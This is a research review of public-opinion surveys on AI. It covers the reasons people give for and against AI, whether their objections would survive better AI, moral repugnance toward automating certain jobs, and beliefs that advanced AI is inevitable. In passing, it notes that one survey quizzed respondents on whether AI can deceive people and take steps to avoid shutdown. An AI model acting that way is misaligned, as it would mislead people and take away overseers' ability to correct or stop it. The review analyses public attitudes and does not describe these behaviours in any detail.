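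The wording of the most popular reason also matters. Shao and colleagues offered time for high-value "work", while Wheeler and colleagues offered time for higher-value "activities". A worker who wants to finish early has no good option on Shao and colleagues' list and probably ticks the closest one. The 69% figure is therefore evidence that people want time back, but not that they want to spend it working.

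Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. It asked about AI in general, and respondents picked their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, with 36%. Only 23% chose making life easier. Respondents therefore most often chose hopes that would help sick or disabled people, while the lists about particular tasks offered mainly benefits to the person answering.

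Respondents also said how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Each of the other harms worried at least a quarter of respondents, but not a majority. Comparing these figures with those for hopes can't show that fear outweighs hope, because people could pick only three hopes but could worry about all 20 harms.

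The fear of dependence seems to be mostly about the future or other people, since those who already rely on AI are, if anything, less worried about it. About a fifth of those who worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

### Verdicts, reasons and conditions in people's own words

For *Why (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues recruited 197 people through an online survey platform. One hundred judged AI systems that do five jobs, and 97 judged five systems that help with personal health. For each system, participants said whether "a technology like this" should be developed and completed a sentence saying why or why not. They then named a condition that would reverse their answer and said whether they would use the system.

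Mun and colleagues scored yes as 1 and no as −1 and reported the averages. Adding 1 to an average and halving the result gives the share of people who said yes. The AI elementary school teacher averaged −0.24, so 38% wanted it developed. IT support averaged 0.66, so 83% wanted it.

| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
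| Interviewer who determines eligibility for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Suggestions for healthier food | 90% | 79% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | 67% | 62% |

With about 100 people per system, chance could move most of these shares by several points, and those near 50% by about ten. Still, the table shows that some people answer differently when asked about developing a system and about using it. At least 17 of the 100 people who judged the telemarketer wanted it developed but would not use it, and at least five of those who judged the AI teacher would use it but did not want it developed. People gave the reasons below for their views on development, though most of the reasons concern what would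 happen once the system was in use.

Mun and colleagues sorted participants' reasons into two kinds. In cost-benefit reasoning, people judge a use of AI by its expected results. For example, one participant wrote that AI medical advice "gives more people access to medical advice and treatment". In rule-based reasoning, people judge a use as right or wrong in itself. Another participant wrote that "having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral".

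Cost-benefit reasoning dominated, appearing in 91% of the answers about IT support and 93% of those about the nutrition planner. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher, at 30%, and the lawyer, at 22%, the two systems that the fewest people wanted developed. But 62 of 100 people opposed the AI teacher, so even if all the rule-based answers came from opponents, about half of the opponents must have given some other kind of reason.

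With other features of the answers held constant, approval was 23 percentage points lower when an answer contained rule-based reasoning and 16 points higher when it contained cost-benefit reasoning. Participants gave their verdict first and then completed a sentence that began with it, so the verdict may have shaped the reason, and the result does not show that thinking in rules turns people against AI. Almost anyone completing "should be developed because" will name a benefit. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, an earlier version of the article, that supporters also have few rules in AI's favor to cite.

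The two kinds of reasoning are also hard to separate. Mun and colleagues give "humans need human interactions in order to learn properly" as an example of rule-based reasoning, but it is also a prediction that children will learn less from a machine, which test scores could prove wrong. Another of their examples mentions overreliance on AI, which is a consequence. If many of the answers about the teacher are like these, the 30% overstates how many people object on principle.

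Mun and colleagues also suggest that people agree more when they reason in the same way. Their evidence is that IT support and the nutrition planner drew the most cost-benefit reasoning and the least disagreement. But both systems were also very popular, and disagreement on a yes-or-no question shrinks as the split moves away from even. A system with 93% approval will show little disagreement however people reason about it.

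Bias was also given as a reason in favor of AI. One participant thought that an AI benefits interviewer "might be less biased", and 66% of the answers about that system mentioned fairness. Across the ten systems, approval was somewhat higher when answers mentioned fairness. These participants may be comparing AI with officials they do not trust to be fair, as British respondents may have done with parking permits.

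### What people say would change their minds

People named three kinds of conditions that would reverse their view of an AI system. The most common was functionality, or how well the system works, which came up in 53% of answers. One supporter of AI medical advice would turn against it if it often failed to diagnose correctly. Usage, or how people use the system, came up in 40%. One opponent of the AI benefits interviewer would accept it for reading and screening applications "but not for making decisions". Societal impact came up in 36%. One supporter of the AI lawyer would object if it put too many human lawyers out of work.

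Only the first place in this ranking is secure, because the order below it depends on which language model sorted the answers. Mun and colleagues used GPT-4o. In the earlier version, they used o1-mini on the same answers, which placed societal impact second with 42% and usage third with 32%. The choice of model also changed how often fairness appeared in answers about the AI lawyer, from 62% to 41%.

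The researchers checked GPT-4o against 100 answers that three people had sorted by hand. Its sorting matched theirs least often on societal impact, so the societal impact figure is the least reliable of the three. The published totals also do not match the separate figures for the two groups of systems. Functionality came up in 43% of answers about jobs and 53% of those about health, so the total should be near 48% rather than 53%. For societal impact, the figures are 45% and 37%, so the total should be near 41%.

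The separate figures suggest that for health, people mostly want a system that works, while for jobs, they care about as much about what happens to everybody else as whether the system works. The AI teacher stands out even among the jobs, because people named a good effect on society more often than any other condition for accepting it, including better performance.

Just 7% of answers gave no condition that would change the verdict. This probably underestimates consequence insensitivity (opposition that would stay the same even if the use proved safe and beneficial), because the question asked for a condition and most people will try to supply one.

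### Why Americans call AI unsafe

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports a far larger set of free-text answers, from the polling firm's online panel. Between April and August 2025, 65% of Americans said they did not trust AI to be safe. The firm also asked "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and analyzed 4,565 answers, leaving out the few people who did not think AI was unsafe or were unsure. Staff sorted the answers with the help of AI, assigning each person one main concern.

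Misinformation and mistakes came first, with 21%, followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%) and dependence or loss of critical thinking (11%). Job loss and other economic effects came fifth, with 9%. Deepfakes and AI that escapes human control each had 8%, and privacy and bias each had 7%. The environment had 2% and cheating in education 1%.

The order depends partly on how Civiqs defined its categories. Deepfakes are mostly a worry about what people will do with AI, and adding them to malicious use gives 22%, just ahead of mistakes. Civiqs's top category also mixes complaints about the technology, such as that AI "hallucinates" sources, with complaints that may be about other people, such as that AI makes spreading misinformation too easy. Grouping them together hides a difference that matters for policy, since a more accurate chatbot would address only the first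 kind.

Civiqs also undercounts every concern, because it counts people who raised several only under the one they expressed most strongly. In Anthropic's survey, people could mark every harm on the list. This difference explains why Anthropic's percentages are so much higher, but not why the order of concerns changed. Job loss ranked above misinformation on the list, at 64% to 52%, but below it in free text, at 9% to 21%.

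The word "unsafe" is probably part of the explanation, because most people would not call losing a job to AI a safety problem, even if they think it is bad. A list can also remind people of a worry that would not have come to mind, while anyone who has used a chatbot can probably remember it getting something wrong. Free text is better for finding out what people will bring up unprompted, and a list for finding out how many share a concern once somebody else has raised it.

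People answering in free text can leave out what they care about but take for granted. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task. In the 2,156 answers they could classify, 66% wanted AI to help or work alongside them, 48% wanted it to carry out the task itself, and 26% wanted both. Only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what it did. Yet when Holm and Ploug asked Danes directly, the respondents generally wanted a responsible human, even for parking tickets. Someone who asks for help with a budget presumably expects to make the final decisions and sees no need to say so.

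### What follow-up questions bring out

Most interview studies used to be small because follow-up questions take up an interviewer's time. In December 2025, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* avoided this constraint by having Claude conduct the interviews. The company invited everyone with an account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked a fixed set of questions, chose follow-ups to suit the answers, and then sorted the interviews into categories.

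Respondents described what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better and more meaningful work by handing routine tasks to AI. Another 14% wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, 14% wanted help organizing their lives, and 11% mainly wanted time for family, friends and leisure.

Many people first talked about productivity but named other goals when the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them. Someone who wanted to automate e-mail, for example, might turn out to want more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". These answers give some support to the suspicion that not all the workers who ticked "high-value work" in the survey by Shao and colleagues wanted to do more work.

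The interviews show that people can give a further reason when asked, but not that this reason was behind their first answer. A person asked for the deeper hope behind a wish to automate e-mail is likely to come up with one, and time with family is an answer that nobody will criticize. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave plausible reasons on request. Anthropic does not report how many people changed their answer, and there was no comparison group that skipped the follow-up questions.

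The interviews also covered worries, and each person could be counted under more than one. The most common was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). The same person often expressed both hopes and fears. A lawyer in Israel used AI to save time reviewing contracts and asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Wheeler and colleagues would have recorded only the hope or only the fear. But everyone interviewed was a Claude user willing to talk to Claude, so the sample probably included few people who reject AI altogether, and some participants may have held back criticism because Claude was interviewing them.

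Shao and colleagues also recorded workers describing how they envisioned using AI in their daily work, and 28% expressed some fear or negative feeling. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable (about 13% of all the workers), 23% feared that it would replace them (about 6%), and 16% said that it lacked human qualities (about 5%). The question was about using AI, so workers who objected did so unprompted.

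People in the arts objected to automating the part of the job they considered their own. Workers in arts, design and media favored automating only 17% of their tasks, compared with 46% across all occupations. One worker wanted AI to make the work less repetitive and tedious but added, "No content creation."

Unreliability therefore comes first in the free-text answers and in the interviews with Claude users and workers, though these studies asked different people different questions. Job loss comes first only when people choose from a list. This pattern is stronger evidence than any one of the rankings, but it doesn't show that unreliability is the main cause of opposition to AI, since it may just be the easiest complaint to put into words.

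Discussion with other people might change people's reasons more than an interviewer's questions do. Support for AI rose in the Norwegian deliberative poll, but that does not show whether participants found new reasons or weighed their old ones differently.

### Testing whether enjoyment matters

People who want to keep a task often say they enjoy it. The survey by Shao and colleagues gives this reason some support, since workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28).

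In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to act as managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI system. Participants saw how accurate the worker and the AI would be on each project, and how much the worker would enjoy it compared with another task. If participants had cared only about results, they would always have chosen whichever was more accurate.

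Participants gave more weight to accuracy than to workers' enjoyment. On average, one point of accuracy counted as much as 3.46 points of enjoyment, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, it took about 35 points of enjoyment on the worker's side to make up for it. Participants also cared more about sparing workers a task they would dislike than about giving them one they would like. One point of accuracy counted as much as 3.0 points of dislike but 4.1 points of enjoyment.

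In a second experiment, with 600 people, Collins and colleagues also described each project as having low, medium or high stakes. One point of accuracy was worth 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. Relative to accuracy, enjoyment counted about half as much at high stakes as at low stakes. So enjoying a task may be a stronger reason to keep AI out of cooking or gardening than out of surgery.

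Participants saw only a few facts about each project, and some may have assumed they were supposed to use all of them. They were also considering somebody else's enjoyment rather than their own. Even so, the experiment shows that enjoyment can change what people choose, which ticking it on a list of reasons can't show. Surveys that ask only about harm or safety will tend to miss this reason, because preferring to do something yourself isn't a concern about either.

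### A catalogue of reasons

The table below lists the reasons that recur in these studies. The percentages are not comparable across a row, because the studies asked different people different questions, and some counted one reason per person while others counted several. "Offered" means a reason was on a list but the researchers published no count. "Mentioned" means participants gave it in their own words, again without a count. A dash means these studies provide no clear evidence, not that nobody holds the reason.

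| | Reason | Lists | Free text | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Saves time | Shao and colleagues: 69% of ratings | – | Anthropic: 11%, for family and leisure |
| For | Takes over routine work | Shao and colleagues: 47% of ratings | – | Anthropic: 19%, to do better work |
| For | Improves quality | Shao and colleagues: 47% of ratings | – | – |
| For | Cures diseases | Anthropic: 48% | – | Anthropic: mentioned |
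| For | Gives more people access to help | – | Mun and colleagues: mentioned | Anthropic: mentioned |
| For | Is less biased than people | – | Mun and colleagues: mentioned | – |
| Against | Makes mistakes or spreads falsehoods | Anthropic: 52%, misinformation | Civiqs: 21% | Anthropic: 27% |
| Against | Costs jobs | Anthropic: 64% | Civiqs: 9% | Anthropic: 22% |
| Against | Makes people dependent | Anthropic: 56% | Civiqs: 11% | Anthropic: mentioned |
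| Against | Helps people do harm | Anthropic: at least 25% | Civiqs: 22%, with deepfakes | – |
| Against | Lacks control and regulation | – | Civiqs: 12% | – |
| Against | Threatens privacy | Wheeler and colleagues: offered | Civiqs: 7% | – |
| Against | Is biased | – | Civiqs: 7% | – |
| Against | Lacks empathy or other human qualities | Wheeler and colleagues: offered | Mun and colleagues: mentioned | Shao and colleagues: 5% of workers |
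| Against | Takes away a task people enjoy | Wheeler and colleagues: offered | – | – |

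## Whether objections would survive better AI

When Americans write down what makes AI unsafe, they mention misinformation and mistakes more often than anything else. If mistakes are really why people object, better AI should change their minds. Researchers have tested this by asking people to imagine much better AI and seeing who changes their answer.

### Imagining AI that does the job better

*Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025) surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. The sample was matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation but was not drawn at random. Participants judged each occupation twice, first assuming current AI and then assuming AI that outperforms people at a lower cost. The 23,570 ratings average ten occupations per person and about 25 people per occupation.

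The public supported automating 30% of the occupations (about 280) with present AI, and 58% (about 545) with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, people resist AI because of how it performs, and that this resistance will fade as AI improves.

The public was at first unwilling to automate 70% of the occupations. Better AI changed that for two in five of those occupations, or 28% of the total, but the public stayed unwilling to automate the rest. Support may have risen for the rest too, but not enough to count as willingness, so AI performance could explain more of the resistance than these figures suggest.

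Counting occupations can also make a modest change of opinion look large. Researchers count a job as one the public supports automating only if support passes some threshold, so a small rise in support can push many jobs over it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 263 jobs start with support between 41% and 50%. Ten more points of support for each would raise the number of jobs counted from 282 to 545, even if nine people in ten gave the same answer as before. In the experiment by Kreps and colleagues, greater accuracy raised support, but not by enough to suggest that most opponents would change sides.

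The results are also uncertain because the same people answered both questions in a row, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected a different answer the second time. The imagined AI was both better and cheaper. Someone might accept a robot baker just to get cheaper bread, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from quality.

SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Shanghai university's repost of a Harvard Business School article, puts support for augmentation at 94% with present AI and nearly 96% with better AI. The article calls these shares of respondents, but they are more plausible as shares of occupations, which is what Friis and Riley otherwise count. About half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI in decisions such as hiring and parole, which would be surprising if only 6% of people objected to AI's help, but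 less so if most people accepted it in 94% of occupations.

### Jobs that stay off limits

About 12% of the occupations stayed off limits to AI however good it was, which Friis and Riley attribute to moral repugnance. According to seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, economists and sociologists have long used this idea to explain why people treat some transactions, such as organ sales, as taboo.

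Friis and Riley developed a scale from 1 to 7 for how repugnant people find the use of AI in a given job. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, it measures the perception that using AI there is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits, and covers concerns about human dignity, betrayal and absolute prohibitions. These are the scores for ten of the occupations:

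| Most repugnant | Score | Least repugnant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

The difference between the two halves of the table is large, but the order within each half means little. With 25 raters per job and a typical spread of about two points, chance could move an average by 0.8 points either way.

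The Institute finds that the protected jobs share features such as caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership. These describe clergy and therapists, but not athletes. The point of a race is to see what people can do, so nobody thinks a car does a sprinter's job better because it is faster. Asking respondents to imagine an AI that outperforms athletes therefore means little. Some may feel the same about childcare, if they think being looked after by a person is part of what a child needs.

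Friis and Riley also compare repugnance with what AI can do. In "moral friction zones", such as school psychology and fraud examination, AI is capable but people reject it. In "latent zones", such as cashier and conveyor operator jobs, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. Fraud examination involves no care or comfort, but it requires judging a particular person's conduct, which Swiss respondents also wanted to leave to people.

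Repugnance explains only part of the resistance that remains. Even with better AI, the public did not support automating 42% of the occupations, but considered it repugnant to automate only 12%. The other 30% include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. People may have doubted that an AI could run a reactor safely enough. They may also care how their bread is made, an objection that isn't about performance and is only weakly moral.

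If employers followed these preferences, the effects would be uneven. The occupations the public resists automating tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White people and women. Friis and Riley warn that resistance to AI could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. The survey did not ask people about automating their own jobs, and Riley doubts they will be as comfortable with automation once it starts happening.

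### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) focuses on people who already oppose AI, and it gives much less reason to expect that better technology would win them over. The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed them outright, depending on the application.

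Most of these opponents said they would still object if the use proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity). Most also considered a little of it as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity) and considered it wrong everywhere, even where other people accept it (universalism). Psychologists regard universalism as a mark of moral judgments. Royzman and colleagues (2011) explain that people generally judge stealing wrong even when told to imagine that the rules or a recognized authority permit it, whereas they treat a convention as binding only where it is in force.

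In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, probably chatbots. These immovable opponents are a minority of the public. If 6% of adults oppose a use and just over half of them are immovable, the immovable group is about 3% of adults. If 44% oppose it, the group is at least 22%.

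How researchers ask the question may greatly affect what people say. Nearly all the answers that Mun and colleagues collected named a condition that would reverse the respondent's judgment, but the question had asked for one. People who are asked whether they would still object to a better AI may like to say that they would.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor best explained how much people moralized the different applications. They used structural equation modeling, which tests how well different assumed hidden causes reproduce the correlations between people's answers. People who moralized AI art also tended to moralize AI legal tools, and one score per person captured the pattern better than a separate score for each application. The researchers interpret that score as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than a set of separate judgments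 about risks and benefits.

Other work also points to a general attitude towards AI. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025), 804 participants across three experiments read about AI systems that detected signs of possible prejudice in politically charged settings. How much they trusted the AI, how fair they thought it was and how willing they were to act on its verdicts depended partly on how positive they were about AI in general.

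But a single factor does not have to be moral. People who believe that technology companies lie about safety have a practical reason to distrust AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions alike, and their answers would correlate in the same way. The factor helps predict who will object, but it cannot explain why opposition is 6% for one use and 44% for another.

The most impressive evidence comes from a follow-up 75 or 573 days after the survey, when the researchers gave participants a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score. If that proportion holds along the whole scale, someone two standard deviations above another person would use AI about a third as much (0.58² ≈ 0.34). So these opinions last, and people give up a benefit to act on them. But the result doesn't show that moral objections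 held them back, since people who simply think AI doesn't work well would also score high and avoid it.

Public discussion of AI has become moral too. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language around AI as around genetically modified food and vaccines. Moral language around AI surged after the launches of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and ChatGPT. Headlines show how journalists write about AI, which may influence readers or reflect what they already think. A headline may also use moral words because somebody did something wrong with AI, not because its writer objects to the technology.

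### How both findings can be true

Friis and Riley find that much of the resistance to AI fades when people imagine better AI, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues find that most opponents would remain opposed. Both findings can be true because the first study counts occupations, using everyone's answers, and the second counts people, using only those who are already opposed.

Imagine 100 people who judge whether AI should take over two jobs. The numbers are made up:

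| | Bookkeeping | Childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Support automation now | 40 | 10 |
| Are undecided now | 40 | 30 |
| Oppose automation now | 20 | 60 |
| Undecided people who come round to better AI | 20 | 15 |
| Opponents who come round to better AI | 6 | 12 |
| Support automation with better AI | 66 | 37 |
| Opponents who do not come round | 14 of 20 (70%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

Someone counting which of the two jobs had majority support would find neither at first and only bookkeeping with better AI, and might report that performance was the main obstacle for bookkeeping. Someone interviewing the opponents would find that most of them reject even better AI for both jobs. Both would be right, because bookkeeping gains its majority mainly from undecided people, whom the second researcher never counts, and the 14 firm opponents are too few to prevent it.

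Actual opinion may not divide this way, but it could. Even for the least popular application in the moralization study, 56% of people did not oppose AI outright, and they are the most likely to change their minds as AI improves.

The two studies also asked about different uses of AI. Friis and Riley's list covers the whole labor market, including many jobs, like file clerk, that few people have strong feelings about. The moralization study covered only a few uses, and several of them resemble the jobs that Friis and Riley found off limits. Artists are in the protected 12%, hearing officers score 5.62 for repugnance, and a romantic companion has something in common with a therapist. A survey about AI in bookkeeping would probably find fewer opponents, and perhaps ones more willing to change their minds.

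People can also have a general moral sentiment about AI and still find it strongly repugnant in only a few jobs. Suppose one woman rates an AI priest 7 for repugnance and an AI file clerk 3, while her neighbor rates them 5 and 1. The woman's ratings are both two points higher, so they differ in their general sentiment about AI, but both rate the priest four points above the clerk.

### Whether a fixed objection is a reason or a rationalization

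The harder disagreement is about what consequence insensitivity means. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues note that people who moralize AI usually give practical reasons for opposing it, but also say that practical improvements would not change their opposition. They infer, as Haidt would, that the opposition came before the reasons. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes their work, says that someone whose objections to AI dissolve one after another is probably feeling rather than thinking.

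*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues that people evolved to see moral violations too readily, because failing to notice a cheat tends to do more harm than suspecting an honest person, and that ethicists now do the same with AI. That could explain why some alarm about AI is excessive. But the same tendency would also produce alarm when something really was wrong, so we can't use it to decide which objections to dismiss.

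One reply is that a principled objection is a reason. Someone who opposes torture even when it works is insensitive to consequences in this sense, and few people would accuse her of rationalizing. Someone may similarly think that a defendant is owed a judgment from a person who can answer for it. A lower error rate doesn't address that objection, so it would be odd if it changed her mind. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* makes the same point about the jobs Friis and Riley found off limits, arguing that some work cannot be reduced to its result. A funeral, for example, requires somebody's presence as well as a service.

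People who know something about the technology raise such objections too. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, a survey of future engineers, 39.8% had moral objections to some technology in AI or robotics and 30.6% had none. The respondents were especially uneasy about systems that make decisions about people in war, criminal justice or healthcare without human oversight. Someone who objected only to a single weapon would count among the 39.8%, so the figure is weak evidence about attitudes to AI in general, but it does suggest that ignorance doesn't fully explain the objections. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is.

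Defenders of principled objections still have to explain why opponents moved by principle talk about practical matters. The simplest explanation is that people can have more than one reason. Someone may dislike AI art both because it uses artists' work without their consent and because it looks bad. If it started to look good, they would still object to the lack of consent, but their complaint about its looks was sincere. People may also choose the arguments they expect to persuade others. And researchers who sort answers into practical and principled can easily misclassify some, as with the rule-based reasons that Mun and colleagues found. None of this rules out rationalization, and the practical language remains the best evidence for it.

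Another reply is that respondents don't believe the hypothetical. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* presents evidence that people see harm in disgusting acts that are supposed to be harmless, and that this perceived harm matters to their moral judgment. Someone asked about a safe and beneficial AI companion may likewise still picture a lonely person getting hurt. She may also have heard companies call their products safe, and so take "even if it proved safe" to mean "even if they told you it was safe". Her refusal would then rest on the consequences she expects, but the survey would record it as independent of consequences.

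If such disbelief is common, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have overestimated how many opponents would never change their minds. Friis and Riley would have underestimated how much support better AI could win, since people who doubted the premise had no reason to change their answer. Even so, better AI may not win much support. Gallup's respondents rate AI's driving and medical advice higher than they did in 2023, but about as many as then think AI does more harm than good.

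Questions that don't mention improvements in AI are an even weaker test of whether objections would survive them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone who objects only because she expects such weapons to kill civilians could agree with all three. The study acknowledges that identifying objections that depend on results would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians.

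Consequence insensitivity is therefore reasonable evidence that a person would still object after hearing that AI had improved, but much weaker evidence of why. It also relies on people predicting their own reactions, and those who object to a hypothetical AI may feel differently after using a real one for a year.

### How much better AI would have to be

A yes-or-no question about better AI cannot distinguish someone who wants slightly fewer errors from someone who wants almost none. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed an experiment that can tell these two people apart. They registered it in May 2026 and planned to run it that month with about 1,500 US adults. The registration gives no results.

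Each participant considers either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and is randomly assigned an AI that either acts alone or works under a person who authorizes or can override each decision. Participants first choose between the AI and the existing human system when the two produce equally good results. They then see the AI improve by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and those who still refuse it see improvements of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Someone who refuses the AI at 10% and accepts it at 20% has a switching point of 20%, and someone who refuses at every step is a "never-switcher".

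Chan and Kurtis measure switching points separately for three kinds of improvement. These are public safety, equal treatment of different groups and cost for AI judges, and military success, protection of civilians and cost for AI weapons. A person might accept an AI judge that treats defendants more equally but refuse one that only saves money. Chan and Kurtis also ask how much worse people would let the AI be in one respect in exchange for an improvement in another.

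Comparing the two kinds of control should help with the dispute over principle. If many people refuse a perfect AI judge that acts alone but accept one with a human in charge, they object specifically to leaving people out of the decision, not just to AI in general. If they refuse both, they may dislike AI in general or believe that machines should have no part in judging people. With 375 participants in each of the four groups, a difference of about seven percentage points between two groups would be hard to attribute to chance.

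The experiment also tests whether participants will give up money to act on their opinions. The researchers set aside $100 for an organization that campaigns against the AI in question, and participants can cancel the donation, halve it, keep it, raise it by half or double it. Keeping it at $100 earns a bonus of 75 cents, while canceling or doubling it earns nothing. Only one participant's choice counts, and that person gives up just 75 cents to change the donation by $100. The task may therefore show which side people are on better than how strongly they feel. For AI judges, the money goes to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which some people may want to support for reasons unrelated to AI.

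Participants can also let a computer pick the donation at random, which earns them 35 cents on average ((0 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0) ÷ 5). Chan and Kurtis treat this choice as a sign of indifference. But if participants know the bonuses when they decide, someone who does not care about the donation should choose for herself and keep it at $100, because that earns her 75 cents.

The switching points also have weaknesses. A 100% improvement in public safety is hard to picture, so some never-switchers may not believe in it. To make the choices feel real, Chan and Kurtis tell participants that they will send a summary of the results to policymakers. Participants who hope to push officials toward a higher standard therefore have a reason to hold out for more than they need. The index of moral repugnance averages eight concerns. Some, including hacking and the risk of escalation, are at least partly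 practical, so a high score would not necessarily mean that a person objects on principle.

Participants end by explaining their choices in their own words, which lets researchers compare stated reasons directly with behavior. Suppose a man writes that AI judges make too many mistakes, but he has just refused one that was 100% better than a human judge. Either his reason doesn't explain his refusal, or he never believed the AI was 100% better. Chan and Kurtis ask about trust in the courts, the government and AI companies, and the answers may help show which is more likely.

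## The belief that AI is inevitable and what it does to attitudes

Someone who would refuse even a perfect AI judge may still expect to face one. Perceived inevitability, the belief that AI is coming whatever the public wants, could make people like AI more or resent it. Most Americans expect very powerful AI, but hardly any research shows how that expectation affects their other opinions.

### How many people expect advanced AI

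The most direct figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports its online survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI that companies are trying to build. "Expert-level" AI would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals by itself. "Superhuman" AI would far exceed the best people at virtually every mental task.

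| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 10% | 11% |
| Nobody should develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |

Half of adults expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards, yet nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must expect something they do not want. Since 75% expected expert-level AI and 56% opposed building it without proof of safety, at least 31% held both views (75 + 56 − 100). The same calculation for superhuman AI also gives a minimum of 31%.

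People who expect advanced AI also seem more likely to want it restrained. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 86% of high scorers expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to support strong regulation. But some questions covered whether AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid shutdown, so a high score partly shows that someone has heard warnings about AI. Those warnings could explain both opinions.

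The descriptions may have raised the forecasts, because they named large companies working on each kind of AI. Respondents also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few believed that, so they were not just repeating what they had read. The firm says it selected everyone at random, but it recruited some of them from a panel, so the sample may not be a probability sample.

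A bigger problem is that the survey asked what people expect to happen, not whether they think it could be prevented. Some of the 75% may expect expert-level AI because they think nobody will try hard enough to stop it, and others because they think nobody could stop it. Only the second group believes that AI is inevitable. The 23% who thought something would prevent superhuman AI are just as mixed, including both people who expect technical obstacles and people who expect governments to step in.

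### Three beliefs that go by one name

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of these:

- somebody will build it;
- somebody will use it on me, or make me use it;
- my objection will change nothing.

A nurse might think that nothing can stop companies from building AI that reads scans, but expect her own hospital to keep relying on radiologists. Or she might expect the hospital to buy the system, but think her union could still bargain over how doctors use it. The Future of Life Institute's survey covers only beliefs about whether AI development can be stopped. Evidence on whether people expect AI to be adopted, and whether they think they can influence its use, comes mostly from what they write in their own words.

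Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports on a February 2026 poll of 1,741 American voters about how they use AI. A recurring complaint among those who avoid it was that companies force it on them, particularly in search engines. One man wrote of the AI answers in Google, "I have no option to not use it." A woman had switched search engines and e-mail providers to escape features she could not turn off. The complaint came up across age groups and parties, though Change Research gives no percentage for it.

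Earlier surveys mostly leave this reason off their lists. An off switch would address it, but a more accurate search assistant would not, because it is not an objection to anything AI does. The woman who changed providers also shows that people can feel they have little choice and still act. Another respondent did seem to think it was too late, calling AI "a can of worms we've opened that we can't close", but she was writing about mass layoffs, which no individual can opt out of.

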